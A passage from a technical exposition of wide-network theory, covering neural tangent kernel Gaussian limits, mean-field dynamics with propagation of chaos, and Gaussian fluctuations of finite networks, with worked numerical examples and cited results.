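For a new input x*, let θ be the list of kernel values Θ(x*, x) for the training inputs x. Its output is

f_t(x*) = f_0(x*) + P_t (Y − f_0), where P_t = θᵀ Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−At)),

and f_0 without an argument is the list of initial outputs on the training set. The limit is again Gaussian, with

mean P_t Y and variance K(x*, x*) − 2P_t k + P_t K P_tᵀ.

Here k is the vector of values of the feature kernel K between x* and the training inputs, and the initial output weights have variance 1. The formula contains two kernels because K describes how the initial outputs vary together and Θ determines how training changes them.

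The worked example uses a second input of length 1 at 60 degrees to the training input. The feature kernel between the two inputs is 0.609, and the input weights add 0.333, so θ = 0.942. At the end of training, P = 0.942/2 = 0.471. The table compares the resulting distribution with others for the same input.

| Output on the second input | Mean | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0 | 1 |
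| Only the output layer trained | 0.609 | 0.793 |
| Both layers trained | 0.471 | 0.805 |
| Bayesian posterior with kernel Θ | 0.471 | 1.247 |

### Why the trained distribution is not a posterior

When training changes only the output layer, the trained network is a sample from a Bayesian posterior, because the part of the initial output at a test input x* that remains after training is independent of the initial outputs on the training set.

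With both layers trained, the coefficients P come from Θ, whereas the best linear prediction of f_0(x*) from f_0 uses coefficients that come from K. The remainder after training, f_0(x*) − P f_0, is therefore still correlated with the initial outputs on the training set. In the example, the covariance is 0.609 − 0.471 = 0.138. If a network's initial output on the training input was too high by 1, its final output on the second input is too high by 0.138 on average. Conditioning on the targets would leave no such correlation. The variance at the end of training is also never below that of the posterior with kernel K, because the best linear prediction leaves the remainder with the smallest variance.

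The trained distribution is not the posterior with kernel Θ either. Its mean matches that posterior's, as Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues note, but the initial functions would need covariance Θ and instead have covariance K. Lee and colleagues conclude that gradient descent on all layers does not sample from the posterior of any probabilistic model, except possibly when K and Θ are proportional. This happens if the activation is the identity and the network has no biases.

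One repair is to add to each network, before training, a fixed random function with covariance Θ − K. The initial functions then have covariance Θ, and the trained functions follow the posterior with that kernel. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) modifies the members of an ensemble so that together they approximate a posterior. The spread of an unmodified ensemble still shows how much predictions depend on the initialisation. In the example, however, its standard deviation of 0.805 would understate the posterior uncertainty under Θ by about a third.

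The result is similar for noisy targets. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues penalise the squared distance of all parameters from their starting values, with strength δ. The final mean then equals the posterior mean for targets with noise variance δ, but the covariance is still not a posterior covariance. The penalty also stops the network from fitting the targets exactly, so some spread remains on the training set. With δ = 0.5 in the worked example, a fraction 0.5/(2 + 0.5) = 0.2 of the initial output remains, so the standard deviation on the training input is 0.2.

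### Deep networks

The same limit holds for a network with several hidden layers if every layer divides its sums by the square root of the number of terms. Consider a layer whose incoming weights are independent standard Gaussians. Given the activations of the layer below, each weighted sum in this layer is exactly Gaussian. Its covariance between two inputs is an average over the neurons below, and the law of large numbers makes that average deterministic as the lower layer widens. Without biases, this gives the recursion

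Σ₁(x, x′) = x·x′/d

Σ_(l+1)(x, x′) = E[σ(u) σ(v)],

where u and v are jointly Gaussian with the variances and covariance that Σ_l assigns to x and x′. The output of the untrained network is a Gaussian process with the last of these covariances. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, state that the result is the same whether the layers go to infinity one after another or all together.

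Jacot and colleagues show that the tangent kernel obeys a second recursion, which starts from Θ₁ = Σ₁:

Θ_(l+1) = Σ_(l+1) + Θ_l · E[σ′(u) σ′(v)].

The first term comes from the newest layer's weights, and the second from the weights of all the layers below. With √2 times ReLU and inputs of length √d, each layer of weights adds 1 to Θ(x, x). A network with one hidden layer has two layers of weights, so Θ(x, x) = 2 in the worked example.

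They prove that the kernel of a randomly initialised network converges in probability to this deterministic Θ, and that it stays there over any fixed stretch of training by gradient descent on the squared error. Their proof takes the widths to infinity one layer at a time. Lee and colleagues widen all layers together and cover all of training, provided that Θ is positive definite and the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Θ. The network's output then stays within about 1/√N of the linearised network's, with probability close to 1. Lower layers still learn in this limit. The activations of individual hidden neurons change by a vanishing amount, but these changes add up to an order-one change in the output.

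These statements hold for networks with explicit factors 1/√N, where the learning rate need not change with width. Many programs omit these factors and draw the initial weights with variance 1/N. The initial function has the same distribution, but the gradients scale differently. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that a single learning rate for all parameters then leaves the first layer and the biases untrained in the infinite-width limit. Choosing the right learning rate for each layer restores the equivalence.

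Experiments agree with the Gaussian description. Lee and colleagues trained 100 tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the outputs followed the formulas throughout training and differed noticeably from those of the posterior from training only the last layer. Jacot and colleagues measured the kernel of a deep ReLU network before training and after 200 steps. The kernel grew visibly at a width of 500 and stayed almost fixed at 10,000. Even so, the distribution of fully trained outputs on a toy problem with four training points was already close to the predicted one at a width of 50.

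The squared error matters here. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss instead, which keeps falling as the outputs for the correct classes grow, so training on separable data never reaches a finite end point. Lee and colleagues observed some outputs growing indefinitely and found that the linearised network could become a much worse approximation late in training. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) reports that in classification the kernel of a finite network eventually diverges from its infinite-width limit. This is compatible with a Gaussian limit at each fixed time, because that limit takes the width to infinity before the training time.

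### How close a finite network comes to its Gaussian limit

*Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan, 2025) bounds the error at finite width, which a limit theorem alone does not. The bound applies to networks with one hidden layer of N neurons, with both layers trained by continuous-time gradient descent. The error is measured with the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square difference achievable by pairing draws from the two distributions. At a fixed training time, the squared distance between the output at a test point and its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times log N / N. Increasing N from 100 to 10,000 divides this bound by 50, and the corresponding bound on the distance by about 7. The constant grows as the smallest eigenvalue of Θ approaches zero.

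The dependence on training time is more delicate. Their bound has the form

r [ a₁ log N / (λ³ N d) + a₂ d (1 + t⁸) / (λ^r N^(r/4)) ],

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Θ, a₁ and a₂ are constants, and r is a number of at least 5 that one can raise if the network is wide enough. The factor t⁸ comes from rare initialisations with a badly behaved kernel. If t grows only as a power of N, a large enough r makes this term negligible, and the theorem therefore claims convergence on all such timescales. The steps of the proof support somewhat less. The authors first compare the network with its linearisation and then the linearisation with the Gaussian, and their bound for the second comparison at a new input is proportional to (1 + t²)/N. This guarantees convergence only while t is small compared with √N. On the training inputs, the corresponding bound is a constant divided by N at all times.

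They also trained 10,000 sigmoid networks at each of several widths between 2 and 256, on a single training point up to t = 10, and found that the distance falls roughly as a power of the width. The rate log N / N is probably not the best possible, since before training the squared distance falls as fast as 1/N². The proof requires a bounded activation function, but they expect the result to hold for ReLU too.

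For deep networks, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues prove a bound of (log N)^c/√N, for some constant c, on the gap between a network and its linearisation. It holds at all training times at once, with or without the penalty. This is consistent with the t⁸ above because the bound holds only with high probability over initialisations, so it can exclude rare bad draws that a mean-square distance includes. For quantum neural networks, whose outputs are sums of measurements on single qubits, *Quantitative convergence of trained quantum neural networks to a Gaussian process* (2024) bounds the Wasserstein-1 distance from the Gaussian limit at all times, even as t goes to infinity.

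An error bound that must also hold uniformly over inputs can be very weak. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) studies ReLU networks with a mirrored initialisation, which sets the initial output to zero and so makes the limit deterministic. Its bound on the output error, over all times and all inputs in a bounded region, is a constant times N^(−1/24) √(ln N). For 10,000 neurons, the width-dependent factor is about 2. Halving N^(−1/24) alone would require a network about 17 million times wider. The experiments of Lee and colleagues suggest that actual errors are far smaller than this worst-case bound.

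### Weights with infinite variance

The output can become Gaussian even if the starting weights are not. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) studies the convergence rate for more general weights. But the weights must have finite variance. With a bounded activation, the central limit theorem requires the average of c² to be finite, and so does the law of large numbers for the part of the kernel that comes from the input weights. If the output weights have infinite variance, both theorems fail.

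*Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2023) draws the weights from stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent copies are added. An index p, above 0 and at most 2, sets how heavy the tails are, with smaller p meaning heavier tails. The distribution is Gaussian at p = 2 and has infinite variance for any smaller p. A sum of N such variables grows as N^(1/p), which is faster than √N when p < 2, so the output needs the prefactor N^(−1/p) if the activation is bounded. ReLU requires (N log N)^(−1/p) because each neuron multiplies two heavy-tailed quantities. The limiting output follows a stable law with the same index p.

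The average of N independent Cauchy variables (p = 1) has exactly the same distribution as one of them. If the weights are Cauchy and the features are bounded, the output therefore stays random at any width even when divided by N, because a few very large weights dominate the sum. Radford Neal pointed out in 1996 that single neurons in such networks can keep a noticeable share of the output, whereas with Gaussian weights each neuron's share becomes negligible.

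The randomness also affects training. The tangent kernel sums squares of weights, which have heavier tails than the weights themselves, and Favaro and colleagues prove that with suitable scaling the ReLU network's kernel converges to a random matrix with a stable law of index p/2. For wide enough networks, gradient descent still reaches zero training error at an exponential rate with probability arbitrarily close to 1. But each infinitely wide network has its own kernel, so two such networks differ in how fast they learn and how they generalise, as well as in their initial functions. No single linear equation describes their average.

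## Output divided by width

At γ = 1/2, a wide network's output stays random while its neurons hardly move. At γ = 1, the initial output vanishes as the network widens, and if the learning rate α does not depend on N, each parameter moves by about 1/N per step. Over Nt steps, these movements add up to order one. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos point out that α can stay constant throughout training because the factor 1/N averages out the sampling noise, which is usually done by gradually reducing the learning rate.

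### The evolution equation

The features now change during training, so a fixed kernel no longer describes it, and one has to follow the whole empirical measure of the neurons' parameters. A neuron with parameters θ = (c, w) contributes ψ(θ, x) = cσ(w·x), and the output g(x) is the average of these contributions over the N neurons. A training step on a pair (x, y) changes each neuron's parameters by (α/N) (y − g(x)) ∇ψ(θ, x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ.

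Take any smooth function φ(θ) and follow its average over the neurons. The choice φ = c², for example, gives the mean square of the output weights. To first order, one training step changes this average by

(α/N) (y − g(x)) × the average of ∇φ(θ)·∇ψ(θ, x) over the neurons.

The neglected terms are of order 1/N² per step, or 1/N over all of training. Replacing the randomly chosen pair by an average over the data causes a total error of about 1/√N. The initial measure converges to μ₀ by the law of large numbers. In the limit, the measure μ_t therefore satisfies

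d⟨φ⟩_t/dt = α E[(y − g_t(x)) ⟨∇φ·∇ψ(·, x)⟩_t], with g_t(x) = ⟨ψ(·, x)⟩_t.

The brackets ⟨ ⟩_t stand for an average over μ_t, and E for an average over the data. The parts have the following meanings:

- α sets the speed of training.
- y − g_t(x) is the current error on x, which is the same for all neurons.
- ∇ψ is the direction in which a neuron has to move to raise its own contribution at x.
- ∇φ converts this movement into a change in φ.

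The equation is nonlinear because μ_t appears twice, once in the average over the moving neurons and once in the output g_t. It contains no random terms, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that it has only one solution from a given μ₀. This solution is the mean-field limit.

If μ_t has a density p(t, θ), the same equation reads

∂p/∂t = −α div(p ∇v), where v(θ) = E[(y − g_t(x)) ψ(θ, x)].

The function v is large where a neuron's contribution would match the current errors. Neurons move uphill on v with velocity α∇v, so αp∇v is the flow of neurons through parameter space. Its divergence is the net outflow from a small region. The minus sign is there because neurons are neither created nor destroyed, so outflow lowers the density in that region.

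We can also write v as E[yψ(θ, x)] minus the overlap between ψ(θ, x) and the population's output. The first term draws neurons towards features that match the targets, and the second pushes them away from features the population already supplies. A neuron depends on the others only through this overlap, which is an average over all of them.

Several groups derived this limit independently in 2018. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, compare the neurons to gas particles and give explicit error bounds for stochastic gradient descent. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, also treat the neurons as interacting particles. Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, study exact gradients in continuous time, allow losses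 other than squared error, and use the limit mainly to prove convergence to a global minimum. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos assume less about the gradients, which need not be bounded.

All these derivations use small steps. Mei and colleagues let the step size go to zero independently of the width N, so the number of steps need not grow in proportion to N. Larger steps can lead to a different limit.

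### Propagation of chaos

In the limit, each neuron follows the equation dθ/dt = α∇v(θ), where v depends on time but is the same in every training run. A neuron's position at time t is a fixed function of its starting point, which is the only source of randomness. *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks* (Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues, 2022) calls this function the characteristic flow. *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime* (2025) finds such a noiseless limit even for dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each step, if the time between two updates of a neuron goes to zero.

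We can see why neurons become independent by comparing each neuron of a finite network with an imaginary copy. The copy starts at the same point but moves according to the limiting v instead of the finite network's. The copies have independent starting points and do not influence one another, so they stay independent. As N grows, the finite network's v approaches the limiting one and each neuron stays closer to its copy. Any fixed group of neurons, say the first five, therefore becomes independent, with each neuron distributed according to μ_t. This is called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence and "propagation" means that it carries over from the initial draw to later times in training.

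Independence explains why the output is not random. If every neuron's contribution has variance V and any two contributions have covariance C, the average of N contributions has variance

V/N + (1 − 1/N) C.

Propagation of chaos makes C go to zero, so the output's variance also goes to zero. At γ = 1/2, the output's variance is N times as large, so even a covariance of order 1/N changes it, as in the earlier example with frozen features. At γ = 1, correlations of this size affect only a finite network's deviation from its limit. This deviation is Gaussian and of order 1/√N.

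Sirignano and Spiliopoulos tested whether the population converges when networks are trained on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 250,000 hidden neurons and plotted histograms of the weights between the hidden layer and the output. The histograms for the three largest widths were nearly identical. The theorem assumes squared error, so it doesn't cover these networks, which classified digits with a softmax output that turns scores into probabilities. The experiment suggests that the population converges in this case too, but it doesn't indicate that the limit matches a predicted distribution.

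Mei and colleagues (2018) tested such a prediction on the simpler task of telling apart two Gaussian distributions with the same mean and different variances. By symmetry, only the lengths of the input weight vectors matter, so the evolution equation becomes one-dimensional and easy to solve numerically. With 800 neurons and 40-dimensional inputs, the histograms of these lengths closely matched the solution throughout training.

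### A kernel that moves

Inserting φ(θ) = ψ(θ, x*) into the evolution equation gives the change in the output at any input x*:

dg_t(x*)/dt = α E[(y − g_t(x)) Θ_t(x*, x)],

where Θ_t is the tangent kernel for two trained layers. The equation has the same form as in the kernel regime, but the kernel is now an average over the moving measure μ_t instead of over μ₀. It therefore comes to depend on the training data, and the network learns features.

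An illustrative calculation shows the effect. Take a single training input x = 1 with target 1, and let the activation be the identity, so that each neuron contributes cw. (The identity is not bounded, as the theorems require, but it makes the equations solvable.) The starting values of c and w are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and α = 1. Then dc/dt = (1 − g)w and dw/dt = (1 − g)c. Training multiplies c + w by a factor e^s and c − w by e^(−s), where s is the error 1 − g accumulated over time. The average of cw is then sinh(2s), and the kernel, which is the average of c² + w², is 2cosh(2s). The output therefore follows the closed equation

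dg/dt = 2(1 − g)√(1 + g²).

| | Start | t = 1 | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output | 0 | 0.907 | 1 |
| Output if the kernel stayed fixed | 0 | 0.865 | 1 |
| Kernel | 2 | 2.70 | 2.83 |
| Correlation between c and w | 0 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Neuron that starts at c = 1, w = 0 | (1, 0) | (1.08, 0.42) | (1.10, 0.46) |

At γ = 1/2, infinitely wide versions of this network would still give different outputs at t = 1, as in the earlier ReLU example. At γ = 1, they all output 0.907. The kernel grows by 41% because training stretches the population of neurons along the direction in which c and w have the same sign, and this growth speeds up training. A neuron that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.10, 0.46) in every infinitely wide network, but which neuron starts there is random.

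The kernel's speed also depends on constant factors in the output. In *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019) multiply the output of the 1/N network by a constant A and slow down time by A², so that the output still changes at order one while the measure moves at a rate of 1/A. They prove that if training changes only the input weights, the output differs from that of a network with a frozen kernel by at most a constant times D^(3/2) t²/A, where D is the number of parameters per neuron. For large A, the network behaves like a kernel method at first, and the features move noticeably only later. Because N goes to infinity before A, the initial randomness has already averaged out.

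Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2022) note in *Infinite-Width Limit of Deep Linear Neural Networks* that the 1/N scaling coincides with the maximal update parametrization (μP) for networks with one hidden layer. But deeper networks have no scaling in which the weights of all layers keep a comparable size and become deterministic.

### When training reaches a global minimum

Even though the limit is deterministic, a kernel that is positive definite at the start no longer guarantees that the training error goes to zero, because the kernel changes during training.

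The output is linear in the measure, so the squared error is convex in it. Training would therefore have no bad local minima if it could change the measure freely, but neurons can only move continuously. Mei and colleagues (2018) give the example of neurons in two separate clusters. As long as the clusters stay apart, the share of neurons in each cannot change, even if a different split would reduce the error.

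Training stops when ∇v = 0 at the position of every neuron. Without a penalty on the parameters, a global minimum requires the stronger condition that v = 0 for all possible parameters (if c can take either sign). Otherwise, adding a few neurons where v is not zero would reduce the error. For example, if all neurons of a tanh network start at c = 0 and w = 0, none of them ever moves, although neurons with other parameters could fit the data.

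Training can also end badly from less artificial starts. Mei and colleagues (2018) trained networks with 800 neurons and an activation function that first falls and then rises, using two initial distributions that differed only in scale. The final error was low for one distribution and high for the other, as the evolution equation predicted.

Chizat and Bach prove that if the limiting flow converges, it converges to a global minimum, under two main conditions. The first is homogeneity. In a ReLU network, multiplying all of a neuron's parameters by a positive number λ multiplies its contribution by λ². For sigmoid activations, the contribution only needs to be proportional to c. The second is that the initial distribution is spread widely enough to separate certain regions of parameter space. The flow preserves this property, so there are always some neurons in directions that would reduce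 the error. Homogeneity then lets these neurons grow until the population leaves a stationary point that is not a global minimum.

For ReLU networks, the condition on the initial distribution in *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) is just that it has a density. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends the theory to non-homogeneous activations.

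Chizat and Bach assume that the flow converges, and their theorem gives neither a convergence time nor a sufficient number of neurons. In their experiments, moderate numbers of neurons were enough, and training all parameters worked far better than training only the output weights of a very large set of fixed neurons. Some convergence rates are now known for the infinitely wide network. *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (2026) proves one for ReLU networks, assuming that training starts near the solution and that the measure that minimises the error is smooth.

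Adding noise gives a more general guarantee. Mei and colleagues (2018) add Gaussian noise to every neuron and penalise large parameters. The noise spreads neurons over all of parameter space, so the limiting equation has a single stationary distribution, to which its solutions always converge. The error of this distribution is close to the minimum if the noise is weak. The convergence time does not depend on N but, judging from the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of parameters per neuron.

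### How the error grows with training time

Whether a finite network inherits these guarantees depends on how long it stays close to its limit. The argument with the twins gives a first estimate. The N twins are independent, so their empirical measure differs from μ_t by about 1/√N. If L bounds how strongly a neuron's velocity depends on its own position and on those of the others, the typical distance Δ between a neuron and its twin grows at a rate of at most L(Δ + 1/√N). Integrating this inequality gives

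Δ ≤ (e^(Lt) − 1)/√N.

With L = 1 and 10,000 neurons, the bound is 0.017 at t = 1 but 1.5 at t = 5, which is too large to be useful. Keeping the bound below a given level for twice as long requires roughly squaring the width, in this case to 100 million neurons.

Mei and colleagues (2019) prove that if the output weights are fixed, the difference between an N-neuron network's average squared error and its limit, at any time up to T, is at most about K e^(KT) √(log N/N), plus a term for the step size. The constant K depends on the data and the activation but not on the number of parameters per neuron, D. If both layers learn, the exponential factor becomes e^(KT³), because the output weights can grow during training and amplify the movement of the input weights. With K = 1 and T = 2, offsetting the exponential factor alone takes about 55 neurons if the output weights are fixed and 9 million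 if both layers learn.

The bound is described as dimension-free, but this applies only to the width term. The step-size term is proportional to √(ε(D + log N)), where ε is the step size. With steps of order 1/N, as in the derivation above, N must therefore be large compared with D.

Mei and colleagues (2018) do not expect a better time dependence in general, because their assumptions allow unstable dynamics. Near an unstable point, a small difference between two populations grows exponentially. More recent bounds avoid exponential growth by assuming some form of stability.

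In *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) prove a bound that grows only polynomially with time and input dimension d. They assume that a small shift of one neuron has little effect on the others on average, and that the landscape is strongly convex near the neurons that define the target. Their main application is a target that depends on a single direction of the input. Finding this direction takes time of order d^(k/2), where k ≥ 4 measures the target's difficulty. A width polynomial in d is enough for the network to follow the limit for that long, whereas the exponential bound would require a width exponential in a power of d.

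Other bounds hold uniformly in time, so a single width suffices however long training lasts. *Uniform-in-time concentration in two-layer neural networks via transportation inequalities* (Guillin, Nectoux and Stos, 2026) proves one for stochastic gradient descent with a penalty on the squared size of the parameters. The penalty must be strong enough for every update to bring two different parameter settings closer together, so that old errors fade. This restriction is severe because, in the limiting dynamics, the same condition draws all neurons towards a common point, and the infinitely wide network ends up computing the function of a single neuron.

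Noise can also make earlier errors fade. Earlier work established uniform bounds for noisy (Langevin) training, but *Propagation of Chaos for Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2025) notes that their constants can grow exponentially as the noise gets weaker. Glasgow and colleagues add that the exponential factor often reappears in the training time.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, use the fact that training slows down as the error shrinks, so they need neither noise nor a penalty. The term that pushes neurons away from their twins is proportional to the remaining output error, which is at most √ℓ_t, where ℓ_t is the limiting network's excess squared error at time t. The total amplification is therefore at most exponential in the integral of √ℓ_t over time, instead of in t itself. This integral stays finite if ℓ_t falls faster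 than 1/t².

If ℓ_t falls at least as fast as t^(−q) for some q above 2, then at all times the squared difference between the finite and the infinite network's outputs is at most a polynomial in d times N^(−min(1, q/6)). With q = 3, increasing the width from 100 to 10,000 divides this bound by 10. With q = 6 or more, it divides the bound by 100, the same rate as for independent neurons. The theorem also covers finite datasets and finite step sizes.

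The decay of ℓ_t is an assumption about the infinitely wide network that has to be established separately for each problem. In simulations on synthetic tasks, Glasgow and Bruna found that the error often fell fast enough if the distribution of neurons that defines the target was sufficiently smooth.

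## Gaussian fluctuations around the deterministic limit

At γ = 1, all infinitely wide networks follow the same path, but a network of 10,000 neurons deviates from it slightly, and each training run deviates differently. Let μ_t^N be the empirical measure of the neurons after Nt steps and μ_t its mean-field limit. The fluctuation is

η_t = √N (μ_t^N − μ_t).

For a smooth function φ of a neuron's parameters, ⟨φ, η_t⟩ means √N times the difference between the average of φ over the N neurons and its average over μ_t. If φ is a neuron's contribution ψ(·, x) to the output at x, then ⟨φ, η_t⟩ is √N times the difference between the network's output and the limiting output g_t(x).

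Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove that η converges in distribution to a Gaussian process as N grows. The output of a wide network is therefore approximately

g_t(x) + ⟨ψ(·, x), η_t⟩/√N,

which is Gaussian around the limiting value, with a standard deviation proportional to 1/√N.

### Why the initial draw and the sample order matter equally

Independent random errors of about 1/N in each of N steps add up to about 1/√N. The choice of training examples therefore makes the average of φ deviate by about 1/√N, about as much as the initial draw does.

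| Deviation in the average of φ | One step | N steps | N steps, multiplied by √N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial draw | – | 1/√N | 1 |
| Random choice of examples | 1/N | 1/√N | 1 |
| Second-order terms in the step size | 1/N² | 1/N | 1/√N |

Only the first two rows survive in the limit. With gradient descent on the full dataset, only the first does.

### A linear equation with noise

To derive the equation for η, one inserts μ_t + η_t/√N into the mean-field evolution equation, in which the measure appears twice. The terms without η cancel because μ_t solves the equation. The terms with one factor of η are of order 1/√N and remain after multiplication by √N. The product of two fluctuations is of order 1/N and drops out. What remains is linear in η:

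d⟨φ, η_t⟩ = α E[(y − g_t(x)) ⟨∇φ·∇ψ(·, x), η_t⟩ − ⟨ψ(·, x), η_t⟩ ⟨∇φ·∇ψ(·, x)⟩_t] dt + dM_t(φ).

- The term with y − g_t(x) carries any local surplus or shortage of neurons along with the limiting flow.
- The term with the minus sign is a correction. If the network's output at x is above the limit, the error y − g(x) is lower than in the limit, and this changes the movement of every neuron.
- M is the sampling noise. Over a short time dt, it adds a Gaussian amount with mean zero and variance α² dt times the variance of (y − g_t(x)) ⟨∇φ·∇ψ(·, x)⟩_t over a random training pair.

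The coefficients depend on μ_t, so one has to solve the mean-field equation first. But they are deterministic, so η stays Gaussian. The initial fluctuation η_0 is Gaussian by the ordinary central limit theorem. Over each short interval, the equation applies a linear function to η and adds independent Gaussian noise, and both steps keep η Gaussian.

The independence is essential. If X is Gaussian and s is a random sign, X and sX are both Gaussian, but their sum is not, because it is zero half the time. Descours, Guillin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Wide Two-Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the group's 2022 proof of the central limit theorem had not established that the noise is independent of the earlier fluctuation. They close this gap by showing that the noise remains unpredictable even given the whole past of η.

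In *On a Central Limit Theorem and Sanov's Principle for Quantum Neural Networks*, Melchor Hernandez (2026) proves the same kind of theorem for an average of N quantum circuits trained by gradient flow.

### A worked example

The network with the identity activation from the previous section shows how the two sources behave. As before, each neuron contributes cw and the target is 1, but c and w now start as independent standard Gaussians. At t = 1, the fluctuation of the output is

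0.126 × the fluctuation of the initial output + 0.092 × the fluctuation of the initial kernel.

The fluctuations of the initial output and kernel are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 2, respectively. The kernel therefore contributes more, 0.185 compared with 0.126 from the initial output, and the total standard deviation is 0.224.

With only one training pair, the order of the examples cannot matter. To include sampling noise, suppose that each step uses the target 1 plus a new random error with standard deviation 0.2. All the standard deviations in this table are multiplied by √N:

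| Training time | Limiting output | Spread from the initial draw | Spread with noisy targets too | Spread of N fresh neurons drawn from μ_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.662 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0.907 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1.63 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 1.73 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.73 |

Training removes the spread from the random initialization, but noise in the targets keeps disturbing the output. The spread eventually settles at 0.24/√N, where these disturbances balance the corrections from training.

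At γ = 1/2, infinitely wide versions of this network with exact targets would have a standard deviation of e^(−2) = 0.135 at t = 1. At γ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.0022 for 10,000 neurons and 0.00022 for a million. Both distributions are Gaussian, but at γ = 1 the Gaussian is only a correction that shrinks to zero as width grows. The equations at γ = 1/2 have constant coefficients, and sampling noise vanishes in the limit. At γ = 1, the coefficients change as the features move, and sampling noise is part of the Gaussian limit.

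### Whether training reduces the fluctuations

The central limit theorem holds on a fixed time interval, so it does not rule out fluctuations that grow very large as the interval gets longer. A natural baseline for their size is the variance of a network made of N new neurons drawn independently from μ_t. Averaging the neurons' contributions gives an output with variance V/N, where V is the variance of a single neuron's contribution. In the worked example, the trained networks fluctuate much less than this, as the last column of the table shows.

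In *Parameters as interacting particles* (2018), Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden argued that the output error shrinks from order 1/√N at the start of training to order 1/N after a training time somewhat longer than log N. For instance, if the error decays as e^(−λt)/√N, it reaches 1/N at t = log N/(2λ). Chen and colleagues describe these arguments as non-rigorous.

For stochastic gradient descent, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden obtain the 1/N scale only if the step size divided by the batch size falls as 1/N². With steps of 1/N in training time, this requires batches of about N examples. They also assume exact targets, so the sampling noise shrinks as the fit improves, unlike in the example with noisy targets.

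Their experiments used ReLU networks of 10,000 to 60,000 neurons on 50-dimensional inputs, with batches of 50 examples, increased to 2,500 near the end. They describe the loss as scaling linearly with width. If they mean that the loss falls as 1/N, the output error falls only as 1/√N, because the loss is a squared error.

Chen and colleagues analyse gradient descent on the full dataset in continuous time. They split the fluctuation of the output into two parts. One is the fluctuation that would arise if every neuron followed the limiting flow exactly from its random starting point. It has the same distribution as the fluctuation from fresh sampling. The other comes from the neurons' deviations from that flow. The total fluctuation u_t then satisfies

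u_t(x) + ∫₀ᵗ E[Γ_{t,s}(x, x′) u_s(x′)] ds = ū_t(x),

where ū_t is the fresh-sampling part and the expectation is over the training inputs x′. The function Γ describes how the network's reaction to a deviation at time s affects its output at time t. If Γ is positive semidefinite, these reactions counteract the deviations on balance, and the time-averaged mean square of u cannot exceed that of ū.

Γ has this property if the neurons start from the final distribution μ_∞ and this distribution is a local minimum of the loss. Training is therefore worthwhile even for neurons sampled directly from μ_∞. For other starting distributions, the results need the further conditions listed in the following table. These results all concern the training inputs and an average over a long time, and they assume that the limiting flow converges.

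| Setting | Sufficient condition | Long-run fluctuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty, and the limit fits the data exactly | Loss falls faster than t^(−4) | Vanishes at order 1/√N |
| With or without a penalty | Negative curvature along the neurons' paths disappears exponentially fast | At most the fresh-sampling level |
| With a penalty | Positive curvature at all final neuron positions, and neurons converge faster than t^(−3/2) | At most the fresh-sampling level |

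Once the limit fits the data exactly, the factor y − g_t(x) in the linear equation is zero and only the correcting term remains. This term shrinks the output's fluctuation along every eigenvector of the tangent kernel with a positive eigenvalue. The fluctuation has no component with eigenvalue zero, which would persist, because it is a combination of the features σ(w·x), and training the output weights can change the output in all of these directions.

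The neurons keep fluctuating. In the worked example, the kernel's spread falls only from 2/√N to 1.41/√N, even though every network's output converges to 1.

Since the fresh-sampling level is at most a constant times the average of c², Chen and colleagues suggest penalising the squared output weights. They tested this by training ReLU networks of 128 to 2,048 neurons to learn a two-neuron function of 16-dimensional inputs, with 20 random initialisations per width. When they trained on 32 examples without a penalty, both the training loss and its fluctuation fell below 10^(−8) within 1,000 iterations. With a penalty, neither vanished, but the fluctuation stayed below the fresh-sampling bound. The theorems require activations smoother than ReLU, so they do not cover these networks.

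In experiments that minimised the exact average loss over all inputs on the sphere, the squared fluctuations stayed close to the expected 1/N scaling for about 1,000 iterations, then decayed faster in the narrower networks. At the same time, the output weights of neurons that did not match the target slowly shrank towards zero, which the paper calls a finite-width effect. The leading Gaussian correction does not include such effects.

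### Several hidden layers

In a network with more than one hidden layer, a random deviation in one layer also disturbs the layers above it and, through the gradients, the layers below it. In *Limiting fluctuation and trajectorial stability of multilayer neural networks*, Pham and Nguyen study networks of any depth, trained by gradient descent without sampling noise, in which each layer after the first averages over the N neurons in the layer below.

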